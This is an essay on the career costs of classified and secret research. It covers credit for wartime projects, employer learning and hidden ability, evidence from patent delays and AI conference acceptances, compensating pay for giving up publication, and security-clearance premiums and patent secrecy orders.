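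For example, take λ = 0.4, V = 10, c = 4, k = 3 and x = 0.25. The manager expects 0.4 × (10 − 4) = 2.4 from a pilot on which he would lose 3, so he refuses. The researcher expects 0.4 × (10 − 1) = 3.6 and goes ahead. If the manager never asks what she is doing, he can expect 2.4 minus his share of the blame for the pilot, 0.75, which leaves 1.65. If he finds out, he will stop the project and get nothing, so he is better off not asking, even when asking takes no effort. Joseph and Poznansky call this "don't-ask-don't-tell".

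They find that secrecy helps with ideas so new that nobody can say whether they will do good or harm, and illustrate this with CORONA, the first American reconnaissance satellite. Donald Quarles, the Secretary of the Air Force, would not let the satellite team build even a mock-up without his approval and refused to start serious development. The team then planned to announce that the project was canceled and restart it covertly under the CIA. The case fits the model, but the Soviet launch of Sputnik in October 1957 changed officials' minds about satellites, so it is hard to know how much secrecy contributed. The Air Force version was also classified, although Congress received and approved its details.

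Secrecy also makes it easier to test promising ideas that would cause a scandal. Under MKULTRA, the CIA's search for a method of mind control, the chemist Sidney Gottlieb had LSD given to people without their knowledge. Allen Dulles, the CIA's director, had several chances to ask about the details but didn't. Frank Olson, a civilian employee of the Army, died after he was secretly given a dose. Dulles then sent Gottlieb a critical letter, but it did not affect anyone's advancement.

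After the program became public in the 1970s, Gottlieb had to testify before Congress, and victims' families sued him. One case could proceed against him but not against his superior, Richard Helms, because nobody alleged that Helms had been directly involved in the drugging. Joseph and Poznansky conclude that this kind of research needs "unscrupulous patriots", who care little about moral or political objections to an experiment but a great deal about whether the finished product will serve the country.

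The model accounts for the blame a researcher may face, but not for lost publications or credit. It predicts that managers will reject a larger share of ideas after secret pilots than after open ones, because researchers use secret pilots for the ideas least likely to succeed. A researcher who pilots ideas in secret will therefore often have a failed project that she cannot mention. Her public reputation will neither suffer from the failure nor benefit from the years she spent on it.

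### Who gets the credit when the secret comes out

Scientists on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, had a short wait for public recognition. Days after the bombing of Nagasaki in August 1945, the US government released an official account of the project by the Princeton physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth. Princeton University Press published it as a book in September and sold all 60,000 copies on the first day, according to *How the First Historian of the A-Bomb Achieved a Misinformation Coup* (Graham, 2025).

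Physicists received most of the credit for the atomic bomb. Censors allowed basic nuclear physics into the official account but cut most of the metallurgy, chemistry and ordnance work, although these had been the harder part of building a bomb. In the foreword, which the Nuclear Museum reprints, General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, thanked "many thousands" of scientists, engineers, workmen and administrators. He also threatened anyone who disclosed more with severe penalties under the Espionage Act, so a chemist who felt left out could not safely correct the account.

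Graham calls Smyth's book misinformation. Frank von Hippel, a Princeton physicist, replied in a letter that the book was accurate and showed project staff and journalists the limits of secrecy. He is right that leaving things out is different from lying, but the omissions had the same effect on credit whatever the motive. According to Graham, today's picture of the bomb as the work of a few brilliant physicists comes from the book.

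Individual papers took longer to appear. Manley (1950) wrote *Secret science* for scientists who were still waiting helplessly for the declassification program to process their work. Even people who had never worked on the bomb faced delays. In 1946, physicists at the University of Pennsylvania submitted a book explaining the science behind Smyth's account. It came out in 1948, after officials persuaded them to drop the discussion of implosion, a method of setting off a bomb by squeezing its core.

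Tommy Flowers, a British Post Office engineer, designed Colossus, an electronic machine for breaking the Lorenz cipher, which the German army used for its teleprinter messages. Britain had ten of the machines by the end of the Second World War, according to IEEE Computer Society (2018). The government made him an MBE, a public honor, and gave him £1,000, but the work stayed secret and he remained largely unknown for 30 years, according to his obituary in The Independent.

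*Dame Stephanie Shirley's personal tribute to Tommy Flowers* reports that a bank refused Flowers a loan to develop his ideas after the war. The University of Greenwich's *Thomas ‘Tommy’ Flowers MBE* identifies the lender as the Bank of England. He could not tell the bank that ten such machines had already worked. He went back to telephone engineering and did well, building the first ERNIE, the machine that picks winning premium bonds, in 1957 and pioneering electronic telephone exchanges. The Crypto Museum judges that the lack of recognition did not help his career but that his wartime experience helped him design an electronic exchange.

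The government declassified Colossus in the 1970s. Flowers received an honorary degree from Newcastle University in 1977 and the Post Office's first Martlesham Medal in 1980, according to English Heritage's *FLOWERS, Tommy (1905–1998)*. However, IEEE Computer Society's *Thomas H. (Tommy) Flowers* describes Colossus as "designed by Alan Turing and others", although the same society's 2018 article credits Flowers and his engineers. People who learn about a machine thirty years late may well assume that a codebreaker they already know designed it.

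The Chinese physicist Yu Min was studying the atomic nucleus when, in January 1961, a senior official asked him to work on the theory of the hydrogen bomb. He accepted at once and spent 28 years in secret work, according to the Chinese Academy of Sciences' *Chinese Nuclear Physicist Receives Nation's Top Science Award* (2015). In 1988, his wife found out what he had been doing. The AFP report *Chinese H-bomb physicist gets top award* (2015) cites a newspaper that puts the secrecy at 30 years, also ending in 1988. President Xi Jinping gave him the country's top science prize in January 2015.

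Yu declined to be called the "father" of the hydrogen bomb, saying everyone involved had worked equally hard. *The short march to China's hydrogen bomb* (Zhang, 2024) describes a large collective effort. The group Yu joined grew to nearly 40 people, and another physicist, Peng Huanwu, took charge of hydrogen bomb research in 1963. Zhang pieced the story together from Chinese memoirs, blogs and other publications because Western literature had so little on it. Most of Yu's colleagues are still little known outside China.

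| Who | How long the work stayed secret | When it came out | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project physicists | About 3 years | 1945 | Immediate fame |
| Manhattan Project chemists and engineers | About 3 years, longer for many details | 1945, in part | Thanks in a foreword, little public notice |
| Tommy Flowers | About 30 years | 1970s, when he was about 70 | Honorary degree in 1977, medal in 1980 |
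| Yu Min | About 28 years | 1988, when he was about 62 | Top national prize in 2015 |
| Richard Garwin | About 50 years | Around 2001, when he was in his seventies | Late credit for the bomb, but already famous for other work |

### What makes the loss larger or smaller

Long secrecy matters most when it covers the years in which a scientist needs a reputation. A young physicist who left Los Alamos in 1945 had a gap of two or three years that everyone understood. Flowers was about 40 when the war ended, and public credit then might have persuaded someone to fund his next computer. He received a medal at 74, too late to help him get that funding.

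Career stage matters for a similar reason. Professors who join a secret project in their fifties already have publications that people will go on citing. Someone who joins straight after a doctorate has little to point to besides the secret work. Hill and Stein found a similar pattern in open science, where losing a race for priority hurt novices' later work most. Age alone is a poor guide, however, because Garwin worked on the bomb in his early twenties and had decades of open work ahead of him.

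Recognition also depends heavily on whether the government ever admits that the project existed. Manhattan Project chemists got too little credit, but after August 1945 they could say that they had worked on the bomb, which would impress people. Flowers could not mention a comparable achievement for thirty years. People on projects that governments never acknowledge are even worse off.

Finally, governments prefer to reveal successes. The United States published Smyth's account after the atomic bomb worked, and China honored Yu after his designs gave it a hydrogen bomb. MKULTRA failed, and Gottlieb became known for what he had done to its victims. Scientists who join a secret project cannot know whether it will succeed. Yu's own early model of the hydrogen bomb was a dead end, and if the program had stopped there, few people outside it would probably have heard of him.

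## How unpublished work hides ability from other employers

A scientist's papers earn credit and show other employers how good the scientist is. To a university or company, a Livermore designer whose nuclear tests impressed expert colleagues could look like a physicist who had produced nothing for ten years. The laboratory knew how good the designer was but had no reason to tell rival employers.

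### How employers learn who is good

Employer learning is how employers revise their estimate of a worker's ability from what they can observe. When someone finishes a doctorate, every employer has roughly the same information, such as the university, the thesis and a few references. Once the person starts work, the current employer sees nearly everything, including clever fixes and failed experiments, while other employers see only what becomes public, mostly papers, patents and job titles.

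In open research, the difference between what a researcher is paid and what she is worth to her employer is fairly small. If a paper shows that she is better than people had thought, rivals raise their offers, and her employer has to match them or lose her. If rivals can't read her work, they offer what they would offer anyone with the same degree. Her employer can then keep her by paying slightly more than that, even if she is worth twice as much.

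The economist Michael Waldman argued in 1984 that an employer may delay promoting a good worker because the promotion would reveal the worker's ability to rivals. Milgrom and Oster (1987), in *Job Discrimination, Market Forces, and the Invisibility Hypothesis*, applied a similar idea to disadvantaged workers, whose skills other employers cannot easily discover until they are promoted. Firms therefore profit by keeping the talented ones in low-level jobs, where they earn less than others with the same education and ability. Scientists on secret projects are in a similar position, although their employer hides their work for security reasons and may not be trying to save on salaries.

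Leaving a job can also make a scientist look less able. In a model that Bruce Greenwald published in 1986, employers make more effort to keep the workers they know to be good, so the workers who leave are weaker on average. Other employers know this and offer them less. A good scientist who leaves a classified laboratory for family reasons cannot easily show that she is an exception.

### What a gap in the record tells an outsider

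Suppose that one researcher in five is strong. In any year a strong researcher has a 50 percent chance of publishing a notable paper, and everyone else has a 10 percent chance. Out of 100 new researchers, 20 are strong and 10 of those publish a notable paper in their first year. Of the other 80, 8 publish one. An employer who sees a notable paper can therefore conclude that its author has a 10 in 18 chance of being strong. This calculation is an application of Bayes' rule:

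(0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.10 / 0.18 = 56 percent

The other 82 people publish nothing notable, and 10 of them are strong, so a blank year lowers the estimate from 20 percent to 12 percent. Three blank years lower it much further:

(0.2 × 0.5³) / (0.2 × 0.5³ + 0.8 × 0.9³) = 0.025 / 0.608 = 4 percent

That is already unfair to some people, since one strong researcher in eight has three blank years through bad luck.

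Now suppose the employer knows that the researcher spent those three years on classified work. Both strong and ordinary researchers would have published nothing, so the gap is no evidence of ability either way, and the estimate stays at 20 percent. The table shows the offers that follow from the estimates if a strong researcher is worth $300,000 a year to an employer and anyone else is worth $150,000.

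| What an outside employer sees | Chance that the researcher is strong | Highest offer worth making |
|---|---|---|
| A new graduate | 20% | $180,000 |
| One year, with a notable paper | 56% | $233,000 |
| One blank year | 12% | $168,000 |
| Three years, two of them with a notable paper | 78% | $266,000 |
| Three blank years, with no explanation | 4% | $156,000 |
| Three years known to be secret | 20% | $180,000 |

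In this example, being able to say "my work was classified" is worth $24,000 a year, even if the researcher reveals nothing else. People on a covert project often cannot say even that, and an employer may conclude from their silence that they were unproductive for three years.

The explanation only returns employers to the estimate they had of a new graduate, and a strong researcher would usually have done better with open work. On average, three years of open work would raise the estimate for a strong researcher to 52 percent and her best offer to about $228,000, so secrecy costs her about $48,000 a year in outside offers. Open work would on average lower the estimate for an ordinary researcher to 12 percent, so secrecy raises his offers by about $12,000.

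### Who chooses hidden work

If secrecy hurts strong researchers and helps ordinary ones, employers may suspect that people who take secret jobs are less talented. Lukyanov, Popov and Lashkery (2025), in *Self-Employment as a Signal*, model a similar choice. In each period, a worker either works in public, where everyone sees a success or a failure, or takes a fixed-wage job where outsiders see nothing. A hidden period leaves the public record unchanged, but the most talented workers gain most from working in public, so employers expect less talented applicants for hidden jobs and offer lower wages.

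Explaining a gap could help much less if strong researchers tend to avoid secret jobs. If they were half as likely as others to accept one, an outsider who knew this would start from an 11 percent chance that someone in a secret job is strong, instead of 20 percent. That is about as low as the estimate after an unexplained blank year.

Secret projects choose their staff, so selection can also work in a researcher's favor. If a project hired strong researchers at three times the rate of others, the estimated chance that a member is strong would rise to 43 percent, and having worked there would be a good credential. This requires the project's hiring standards to be well known. A security clearance is not evidence of the same kind, because the background check tests whether people can keep secrets, not whether they are good at physics.

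Workers with a poor public record can also get trapped in the model, because they prefer the fixed wage and the hidden work adds nothing to their record. A scientist who joined a secret laboratory after a slow start could get stuck in a similar way, even after doing excellent work there. Lukyanov and his coauthors offer no data on how often this happens.

There is better evidence that people benefit when outsiders learn how much hidden work they have done. GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, shows a calendar of each user's contributions. Until May 2016 the calendar counted only contributions to public projects. GitHub then let users include the number of their private contributions, mostly to their employers' confidential code, without showing the content. *Big Data and Bigger Firms* (Gupta, Nishesh and Simintzi, 2025) followed about 300,000 people in the United States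 before and after the change.

Once other employers could see a count of people's private output, those whose output was one standard deviation higher moved to firms with more than 1,000 employees 5.2 percent more often, relative to the average rate. The increase lasted for the three years studied. Productive people with little experience, less schooling or a degree from a less prestigious university also moved to large firms more often, which suggests that the count partly replaced the usual credentials. Large firms kept their own productive staff by promoting them, which fits Waldman's argument, because delaying a promotion could no longer hide a person's ability from rivals.

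The effect is modest, and a secret laboratory would find it hard to copy because a count of each scientist's reports might help a foreign intelligence service work out when a project was speeding up. GitHub users could also show a daily count, whereas a cleared scientist can often give only the employer's name and dates of employment.

### Eighteen months of hidden patents

The US patent office normally keeps an application confidential for 18 months after filing, which allows a test of what happens when only the current employer knows how good a piece of research is. Alice Wu used this delay in *Reveal or Conceal?* (2023) to study people with doctorates in computer science. Wu listed about 96,000 graduates of the 60 leading American departments, found LinkedIn profiles for more than 40,000, and matched these graduates to their conference papers and patent applications.

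About 24 percent of papers by industry researchers had a matching patent application from around the same time. Other researchers later cited these papers more often, so an application was a sign of better work. Rivals did not know the application existed for 18 months.

Wu compared coworkers at firms outside a top group (Google, Facebook, Amazon, Microsoft, IBM and Apple). Researchers with a new paper but no patent application were 27 percent more likely to change employers in the next year than those with no paper. Researchers with both a paper and an application had done better work, yet they moved less often than those with only a paper. The order reversed after the applications became public. When Wu looked three years ahead, researchers with both were 13 percent (1.8 percentage points) more likely to change employers than those with only a paper, and 35 percent (1.3 percentage points)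 more likely to join a top firm. The 2025 version of Wu's paper reports the same delay and finds that a conference paper doubles the chance of moving to a top firm in the following year.

Wanting credit for the patent probably does not explain why researchers stayed, because American law requires an application to name every inventor, including those who leave. Wu also found that receiving a granted patent did not affect mobility once more recent research was taken into account. Researchers seem to have rarely told rivals about their applications. Wu found no mention of an unpublished application in a random sample of papers, and nearly all the patents listed on LinkedIn had already been granted. Nondisclosure agreements made it risky to reveal unpublished applications.

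Wu's model also shows how a lack of information affects the jobs people get. An employer divides each worker's time between routine work and research, depending on how good it thinks the worker is. A simplified version uses the numbers from the example above. Routine work produces 1 unit a year. Full-time research has a 50 percent chance of producing a finding if the researcher is strong and a 10 percent chance otherwise, and a finding is worth 5 units. Research time also has a cost, such as computing power, that rises with the square of the time spent. If *q* is the chance of a finding and *t* the share of time spent on research, the worker produces:

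1 + *t* × (5*q* − 1) − *t*²/2

The employer does best by setting *t* to 5*q* − 1, kept between 0 and 1. An employer who knows that a researcher is strong has *q* = 0.5 and assigns her to research full time. One who has seen a single notable paper estimates *q* at 0.32 and assigns her to research 61 percent of the time. One who knows only that she spent three years on secret work estimates *q* at 0.18 and gives her no research time. Better pay would not make up for this if she wanted to do research, and she would have few chances to prove the new employer wrong.

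In Wu's data, scientists whose papers were paired with a patent application went on to write more papers than scientists whose papers were not, and the gap was wider among those who stayed with their employer than among those who moved. The model predicts this if new employers cannot tell the two groups apart. It also suggests that secrecy can benefit people who stay. Giving someone difficult research can reveal their talent to rival employers, so less productive firms in the model assign less of it. A secret laboratory runs little of this risk, so it can give its best people the hardest problems.

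### How much the information is worth

The 2023 version estimated that innovation would rise by about 5 percent if firms disclosed patent applications at the same time as papers. The 2025 version puts the gain from disclosing them a year sooner at only 1 percent. It also estimates that the innovation output of early-career computer scientists would fall by 16 percent if employers learned nothing from scientific publications, a case closer to that of a secret laboratory.

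Wu attributes 30 percent of that loss to poorer matching of people with firms and 70 percent to poorer use of people within firms. Poorer use probably matters less in a secret laboratory, where managers can read everything their staff write. Poorer matching alone would reduce innovation by about 5 percent. These are estimates of lost innovation across a whole labor market, not of the pay an individual scientist would lose.

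Economists also disagree about how much more current employers know than outsiders. *Signaling and Employer Learning with Instruments* (2021) cites evidence from wage changes that current employers have an advantage, but also research by Uta Schönberg that found little difference for less educated workers. Wu's results fit Schönberg's conclusion that the advantage is greater for more skilled workers, who include nearly everyone who would do classified research.

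### What one AI paper does for a career

People who publish may differ from those who do not in ways that employers would notice anyway. Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026), in *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, address this by comparing authors whose papers a conference accepted with similar authors whose papers it rejected. They used the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the three leading AI conferences, which releases referees' scores for both accepted and rejected papers. Three or four referees usually score each paper from 1 to 10, with 6 meaning marginally acceptable. Editors accepted more than 80 percent of papers with average scores above 6.5 and rejected most of those with averages below 5. Between those averages, acceptance depended heavily on which editor handled the paper.

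About 18,000 people submitted to ICLR for the first time between 2017 and 2020. The study excludes those already at one of the six top firms and gives more weight to rejected authors who resembled the accepted ones in their scores, age, education and earlier jobs. Acceptance raised the chance of working at a top firm by 2.9 percentage points a year later, and by 4.5 to 6.7 points over the following two years. After the weighting, accepted authors' average score was still 0.38 points higher, so slightly better papers may explain a little of the gain.

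Students and postdocs benefited most. Their chance of working at a top firm was 9.4 percentage points higher in the third year, compared with about 2 points for people already in academic jobs. This fits the model by Lukyanov and colleagues, in which each new result matters less as a record grows. If an employer's estimate rests on 1 success in 5 attempts, another success raises it from 20 to 33 percent. If it rests on 10 successes in 50, another raises it from 20 to only 22 percent. New graduates who go into classified work therefore give up the papers that would have changed employers' estimates of them most. Some scientists also accept lower pay early on in return for the right to publish.

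Male students and postdocs whose papers ICLR accepted became more likely to join top firms but not to get tenure-track jobs, the university posts that can become permanent. Acceptance raised women's chance of getting a tenure-track job by about 7 percentage points one to two years later, but did not make them more likely to join top firms. Secrecy might therefore deprive men and women of different opportunities, although the sample included only 728 female students and postdocs.

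Some of the gain may come from attending the conference. Companies pay between $5,000 and $100,000 to sponsor ICLR and recruit there. Acceptance raised the chance that students and postdocs would join one of the smaller sponsors within a year by about 1 percentage point, but it had no effect on their chance of joining companies that sponsored ICLR only in the year before or after. A scientist who cannot present any work would also miss this chance to meet recruiters.

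### Companies hide work too

Joining a top firm sharply reduces how much researchers publish. Miserocchi and colleagues compared people who moved to one of the six firms with people who took tenure-track jobs. Five years later, the annual publications of those who joined the firms had fallen by about 57 percent relative to those of the tenure-track group. The fall was 46 percent for AI papers and 65 percent for other computer science papers. These figures overstate the fall if researchers publish more than usual just before a move to attract offers, and understate it if their output would otherwise have kept rising.

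Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026) tracked 42,000 AI researchers and found that those who moved to industry published less but patented more. Company researchers therefore still have a public record, since patent applications are normally published after 18 months. Miserocchi and colleagues found that people who joined top firms became more likely to write highly cited AI papers, but less likely to write any paper that others cited.

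Researchers who can publish occasionally keep much of the benefit of an open career, which classified work would remove completely. Suppose that working at a company cuts everyone's chance of publishing a notable paper in a given year by 57 percent, to 21.5 percent for strong researchers and 4.3 percent for others, and that rival employers know this. A paper still raises rivals' estimate of the chance that a researcher is strong to 56 percent, because strong researchers remain five times as likely to write one. One blank year lowers the estimate to 17 percent, and three lower it to 12 percent, compared with 4 percent if the company did not reduce publishing. The data end in 2023, too early to show the full effect of Google DeepMind's tighter rules on publication.

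Universities also respond to public records. *Measuring Science*, by Hager, Schwarz and Waldinger, examines the first database of scientific citations. The database covered only some journals and years, so the citations it included could affect scientists' careers in a way that the missing ones could not. It led highly cited scientists and highly ranked departments to match more closely, and "hidden stars" in lower-ranked departments gained more than others. Many good scientists had evidently gone unnoticed even though anyone could read their papers.

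### Ways to show ability without papers

None of these studies followed people through years of complete secrecy. The patent applications in Wu's study stayed hidden for 18 months, and their authors had already published a paper on the same work. Authors whose papers ICLR rejected could submit them elsewhere. Extending these results to someone with ten secret years could understate the loss, because the gap is much longer, or overstate it, because employers who know about the secrecy would look for other evidence of ability.

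References are the most obvious substitute for publications. A former supervisor can often say that someone was among the best in a laboratory without saying what the person did. Suppose supervisors praise 80 percent of strong researchers this highly and 30 percent of the others. One such reference raises an employer's estimate of the chance that a candidate is strong from 20 to 40 percent, and two independent ones raise it to 64 percent, which is more than a single notable paper does. But outsiders cannot check the praise against the work, and supervisors have a reason to say little about good researchers they want to keep and to overpraise poor ones they want to lose.

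Interviews test ability more directly, since a cleared scientist can still solve an unclassified problem at a blackboard. But employers usually decide whom to interview partly from publications, so interviews help only the scientists who are invited to one.

Other employers may learn more about a scientist's ability through private networks. Scientists who leave a secret laboratory take their opinions of former colleagues with them, and defense contractors and other agencies may employ people who know the work. One well-informed rival can be enough to push up a scientist's pay if it is free to make an offer. But rivals may have agreed not to recruit from each other, as large technology companies once did, and agencies of the same government could reach such an understanding more easily. People outside this cleared world have little information about a scientist's work. The bank that turned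 down Tommy Flowers for a loan, for example, had no way to ask anyone about Colossus.

Publication records may be becoming a less useful sign of ability, because AI can help people write papers they do not fully understand. *Game theory of academic effort and hiring in the age of AI* (2026) describes how recruiters have long treated a paper in a respected journal as evidence of expertise, often without examining it closely, especially in mathematics and theoretical science. The paper uses a mathematical model to explore how hiring reforms might affect study and recruitment. A working group in theoretical computer science has proposed that recruiters read at most three works per applicant and test candidates with chalk talks.

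If AI raised an ordinary researcher's chance of producing a notable paper in a given year from 10 to 40 percent, and left a strong researcher's at 50, a notable paper would raise an employer's estimate of the chance that a scientist is strong only from 20 to 24 percent. Three years without one would lower the estimate to 13 percent instead of 4. Scientists leaving secret work would lose less by having no papers, and chalk talks would let them compete on nearly equal terms. They would still need up to three works for recruiters to read.

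## Pay, equity and patents

Employers that cannot let scientists publish can pay them more instead. Economists call the extra money compensating pay, the amount needed to get a worker to accept an unattractive feature of a job, such as danger, night shifts or a ban on publishing. In corporate research, a typical scientist seems to want about a fifth more salary to give up publishing, though many would do so for nothing. Government scientists usually lose much more by having no shares that could make them rich.

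### Comparing offers made to the same scientist

Comparing salaries in jobs that allow publishing with salaries in jobs that forbid it can give the wrong estimate of compensating pay, because employers that allow publishing also tend to hire better scientists, who would earn more anywhere. Suppose a strong scientist could earn $100,000 at a secretive company or $80,000 at an open one, and an average scientist could earn $75,000 or $60,000. Both would have to accept 20 percent less to publish. But if the strong scientist takes the open job and the average one takes the secretive job, someone comparing their salaries of $80,000 and $75,000 would conclude that open jobs pay better.

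In *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (1999), the MIT economist Scott Stern avoided this problem by comparing several offers made to the same person. He surveyed biologists with doctorates who were looking for permanent research jobs in 1998 and 1999, recruiting them through four research institutions, two job fairs and a website where biologists posted their résumés. Of the 107 who supplied data, 66 had more than one research offer, and those 66 had 166 such offers in total. They told Stern what each job paid, whether it allowed them to publish, and whether it came with a bonus or stock options.

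When Stern compared all the job offers, regardless of who received them, jobs that allowed publishing paid about 3 percent more, a difference that could be due to chance. When he compared only offers made to the same person, jobs that allowed publishing paid about 24 percent less. A biologist with a $60,000 offer from an employer that allowed papers could therefore expect about $79,000 from one that did not. The result held when Stern accounted for bonuses, stock options, chances of promotion and the type of employer.

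The working paper's abstract rounds the pay gap to a 25 percent discount for jobs that allow publishing, while its introduction gives a 25 percent premium for jobs that do not. These are different quantities, since it takes a 33 percent raise to reverse a 25 percent pay cut. The abstract of the journal version (Stern, 2004) gives no percentage. *Scientific workforce*, a set of MIT lecture notes (Williams, 2015), puts the 2004 estimate with additional controls at a discount of about 20 percent. Converted exactly, the discount is 17 percent, which means that jobs without publishing paid 21 percent more. The widely quoted 25 percent is therefore probably too high.

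Both figures depend on a small number of offers. More than 90 percent of the jobs in the 1999 sample allowed publishing, and Stern had complete enough salary data for only 123 offers, so only about a dozen could have forbidden it. The gap also shrank and became only marginally significant when he left out universities, which pay less for many reasons besides the freedom to publish. In the 2004 version, Stern ran some checks on the method and found that biologists with one offer had received similar kinds of offers to those with several, and that accepted offers resembled rejected ones.

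Stern's estimate may also understate the extra pay scientists need to give up publishing. Companies that allow publishing may get better research, because their staff hear about new discoveries earlier, and these companies may share some of the gain with their scientists. Suppose the right to publish is worth $20,000 a year to a biologist and also makes her research worth $15,000 a year more to the company, and she can bargain for a third of that $15,000. The open company will then offer her $15,000 less than a secretive one would, $20,000 for the right to publish minus her $5,000 share. She still prefers the open job by $5,000, so a secretive employer would have to pay at least $20,000 more than the open company to hire her, although the gap in offers is only $15,000.

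Scientists may want to publish because they enjoy recognition or because papers help them get their next job. Williams points out that Stern's data cannot separate these motives. Some of the compensating pay may therefore cover the damage that hidden work does to a scientist's prospects with other employers, so adding that damage to Stern's estimate could count part of it twice.

### What young scientists would charge

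Stern measured the pay gap in the market. Henry Sauermann and Michael Roach studied how much the price scientists put on publishing varies from one person to another by asking people who were about to enter the job market. Their paper *The Price of Silence* describes an early version of the study with 1,400 junior life scientists. Each gave the lowest salary they would accept for research jobs at companies that differed only in how much they let staff publish. Someone who wanted $100,000 with publishing and $118,000 without it valued the right to publish at 18 percent of the lower salary.

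The full study, *Not all scientists pay to be scientists* (Sauermann and Roach, 2014), covered more than 1,900 PhD candidates in science and engineering. The median candidate would have wanted 18 percent more pay to take a job that did not allow publishing, according to a summary by Harvard Business Review (2015). That is close to Stern's 2004 figure, although the two studies used different methods and Stern looked only at biologists. But 24 percent of the candidates would have given up publishing for no extra pay, and the share was over a third among those most likely to go into industrial research. Some others would not have given it up for almost any salary.

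Candidates who cared a lot about recognition from their peers or about contributing to society asked for more pay to give up publishing, as did those who thought themselves highly able or were training at top institutions. Candidates who cared a lot about money asked for less. An earlier paper, *Not All Scientists pay to be Scientists* (Sauermann and Roach, 2011), reports that abler scientists expect higher salaries whether or not they can publish. An employer that allows publishing therefore can't hire them at a discount, and one that forbids it has to pay them even more.

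These differences matter because a secret project does not need to persuade everyone. It could recruit nearly a quarter of the candidates in this survey without paying extra. To recruit half while paying everyone the same premium, it would have to offer 18 percent. Beyond that the premium would keep rising, and no realistic salary would attract the last few.

Scientists who want the least extra pay to give up publishing would probably be somewhat weaker on average. Sauermann and Roach warn companies that hiring people who don't care about publishing to save money may leave them with less able staff. Their finding also gives other employers some reason to suspect that scientists who choose jobs where they can't publish are not the strongest. But the link is only a tendency, and hundreds of the candidates wanted no extra pay, so a careful recruiter could probably find some excellent scientists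 among them.

The candidates were pricing an ordinary company job. People on a covert project, who cannot even name their field to the next employer, might ask for more than 18 percent. People may also ask for more or less in a questionnaire than they would in real life, and nobody has checked these answers against the jobs the candidates later took.

### What governments pay for secrecy

A 2006 Russian government decree gives people with permanent access to state secrets a monthly supplement, calculated as a percentage of their basic salary. The supplement is 50 to 75 percent for access to information "of special importance", the highest level, and 30 to 50 percent for top secret information. For secret information, it is 10 to 15 percent if the authorities ran a background check on the person, and 5 to 10 percent if they did not. Within each range, managers consider how much secret material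 the person handles and how long it will stay secret. Russian law also favors people with access to secrets when an employer cuts staff and has to choose between otherwise equal workers.

The supplement for ordinary secrets is smaller than the 18 percent that the median American PhD candidate wanted, while the top rate is about three or four times as large. But the percentages apply to basic salary, which is often only part of a Russian state employee's income, so total income often rises by a smaller percentage. The money also has to make up for restrictions on foreign travel, and it goes to clerks and engineers as well as to scientists who would otherwise publish.

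The United States has no general supplement of this kind, and most evidence on what a security clearance is worth comes from job boards. ClearanceJobs' *The 2024 Security Clearance Compensation Report* (2024) gives the average total pay that survey respondents reported, by type of clearance.

| Type of clearance | Average total pay | Share of respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Department, Secret | $97,070 | 34% |
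| Defense Department, Top Secret | $121,290 | 12% |
| Defense Department, Top Secret with access to compartments | $127,050 | 34% |
| Energy Department, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories | $119,808 | 2% |
| Intelligence agency, such as the CIA or NSA | $154,161 | 6% |

People with a Top Secret clearance earned 25 percent more than people with a Secret clearance. Access to compartments added only about 5 percent, although it brings much tighter limits on what people can discuss with colleagues. Passing a polygraph test was associated with a larger pay gap. In ClearanceJobs' *Compensation Report 2025* (2025), people who had passed one of the more intrusive kinds averaged $141,299, nearly $30,000 more than people without a current test.

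Much of this gap may have nothing to do with secrecy. Senior people tend to hold higher clearances, and engineers earn more than guards. Occupation does not explain all of it, since ClearanceJobs' *Want a 30k Pay Raise* (2025) reports that in fields such as IT and engineering, a Secret clearance goes with pay of about $100,000, and a Top Secret clearance with compartments can add more than $30,000. But employers also pay for clearances because they are scarce. *What a Security Clearance Is Actually Worth* (2026), an article from another job board, reports that a new Top Secret clearance takes about 243 days to process, whereas an existing one transfers between employers in a day on average. A contractor that needs someone next month will pay extra to avoid the wait, even if that person does not mind keeping secrets.

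The same article notes that no official figure for the clearance premium exists, because federal wage statistics do not isolate it. The survey also relies on self-reported earnings. It is therefore reasonable to conclude that workers with higher clearances earn more, a pattern that still held in ClearanceJobs' *From Secret to TS SCI to Full Scope Poly* (2026). But it does not follow that the government pays them 25 or 30 percent extra to keep their work secret.

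Scientists employed directly by the government may receive no extra pay to compensate for the career harm of secret work, and may earn less than they would in a private company. The Congressional Budget Office (2024) compared federal workers with similar people in private companies and found that the government spent more than private employers on workers with less education, but less on the most highly educated, the group that includes research scientists. Federal pay had also fallen relative to private pay by 2022, mainly because Congress had approved smaller raises than those in the private sector.

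### Why secret work creates no shares to own

Besides a salary, a successful inventor can earn money from shares in a start-up, which become valuable when customers buy its product and investors expect more sales. Someone who invents a better way to detect submarines for a navy laboratory can't start a company to sell it, show it to investors or license it to a foreign firm. The government is usually the only legal buyer, and it already owns the invention. The inventors of RSA, by contrast, held company shares that they could sell.

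Private contractors are a partial exception. A company can do classified government work and still sell shares to the public, because investors can see its revenue without knowing everything it makes. SpaceX launches secret satellites for the US government, and its stock-market listing in June 2026 reportedly made millionaires of about 4,400 of its roughly 22,000 workers. But investors were also buying into a large unclassified business in commercial launches and satellite internet. A company with one customer and products it cannot describe would find it harder to attract investors, and government contracts often limit profit. Scientists at a state-owned laboratory have no shares in it.

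### Patents that nobody may read

A patent lets inventors stop others from using their invention for about 20 years, in return for making it public. Secrecy prevents that disclosure, which was one reason GCHQ's managers ruled out a patent on public-key cryptography.

Under the US Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the patent office can put a secrecy order on an application if a defense agency believes that publishing the invention would harm national security. The inventor may not then disclose the invention without permission or apply for a patent abroad, and the office will not grant the patent while the order lasts. Each order lasts up to a year, but the government can keep renewing it. Inventors who violate an order risk two years in prison and the loss of their patent rights. Roughly 6,000 orders were in force in the early 2020s, according to counts collected by the Federation of American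 Scientists. Some cover inventions that people made with their own money and without a security clearance.

An inventor can ask the government to pay for the damage a secrecy order causes. The inventor must show what the invention would have earned, which is difficult when nobody was allowed to sell it. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 forbids patents altogether on inventions that are useful only in an atomic weapon.

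Scientists on the Manhattan Project signed over their patent rights to the government for a nominal dollar. The physicist Richard Feynman recalled in his memoirs that he insisted on getting his dollar for ideas about ways to use nuclear energy, and that the patent officer had to pay him out of his own pocket.

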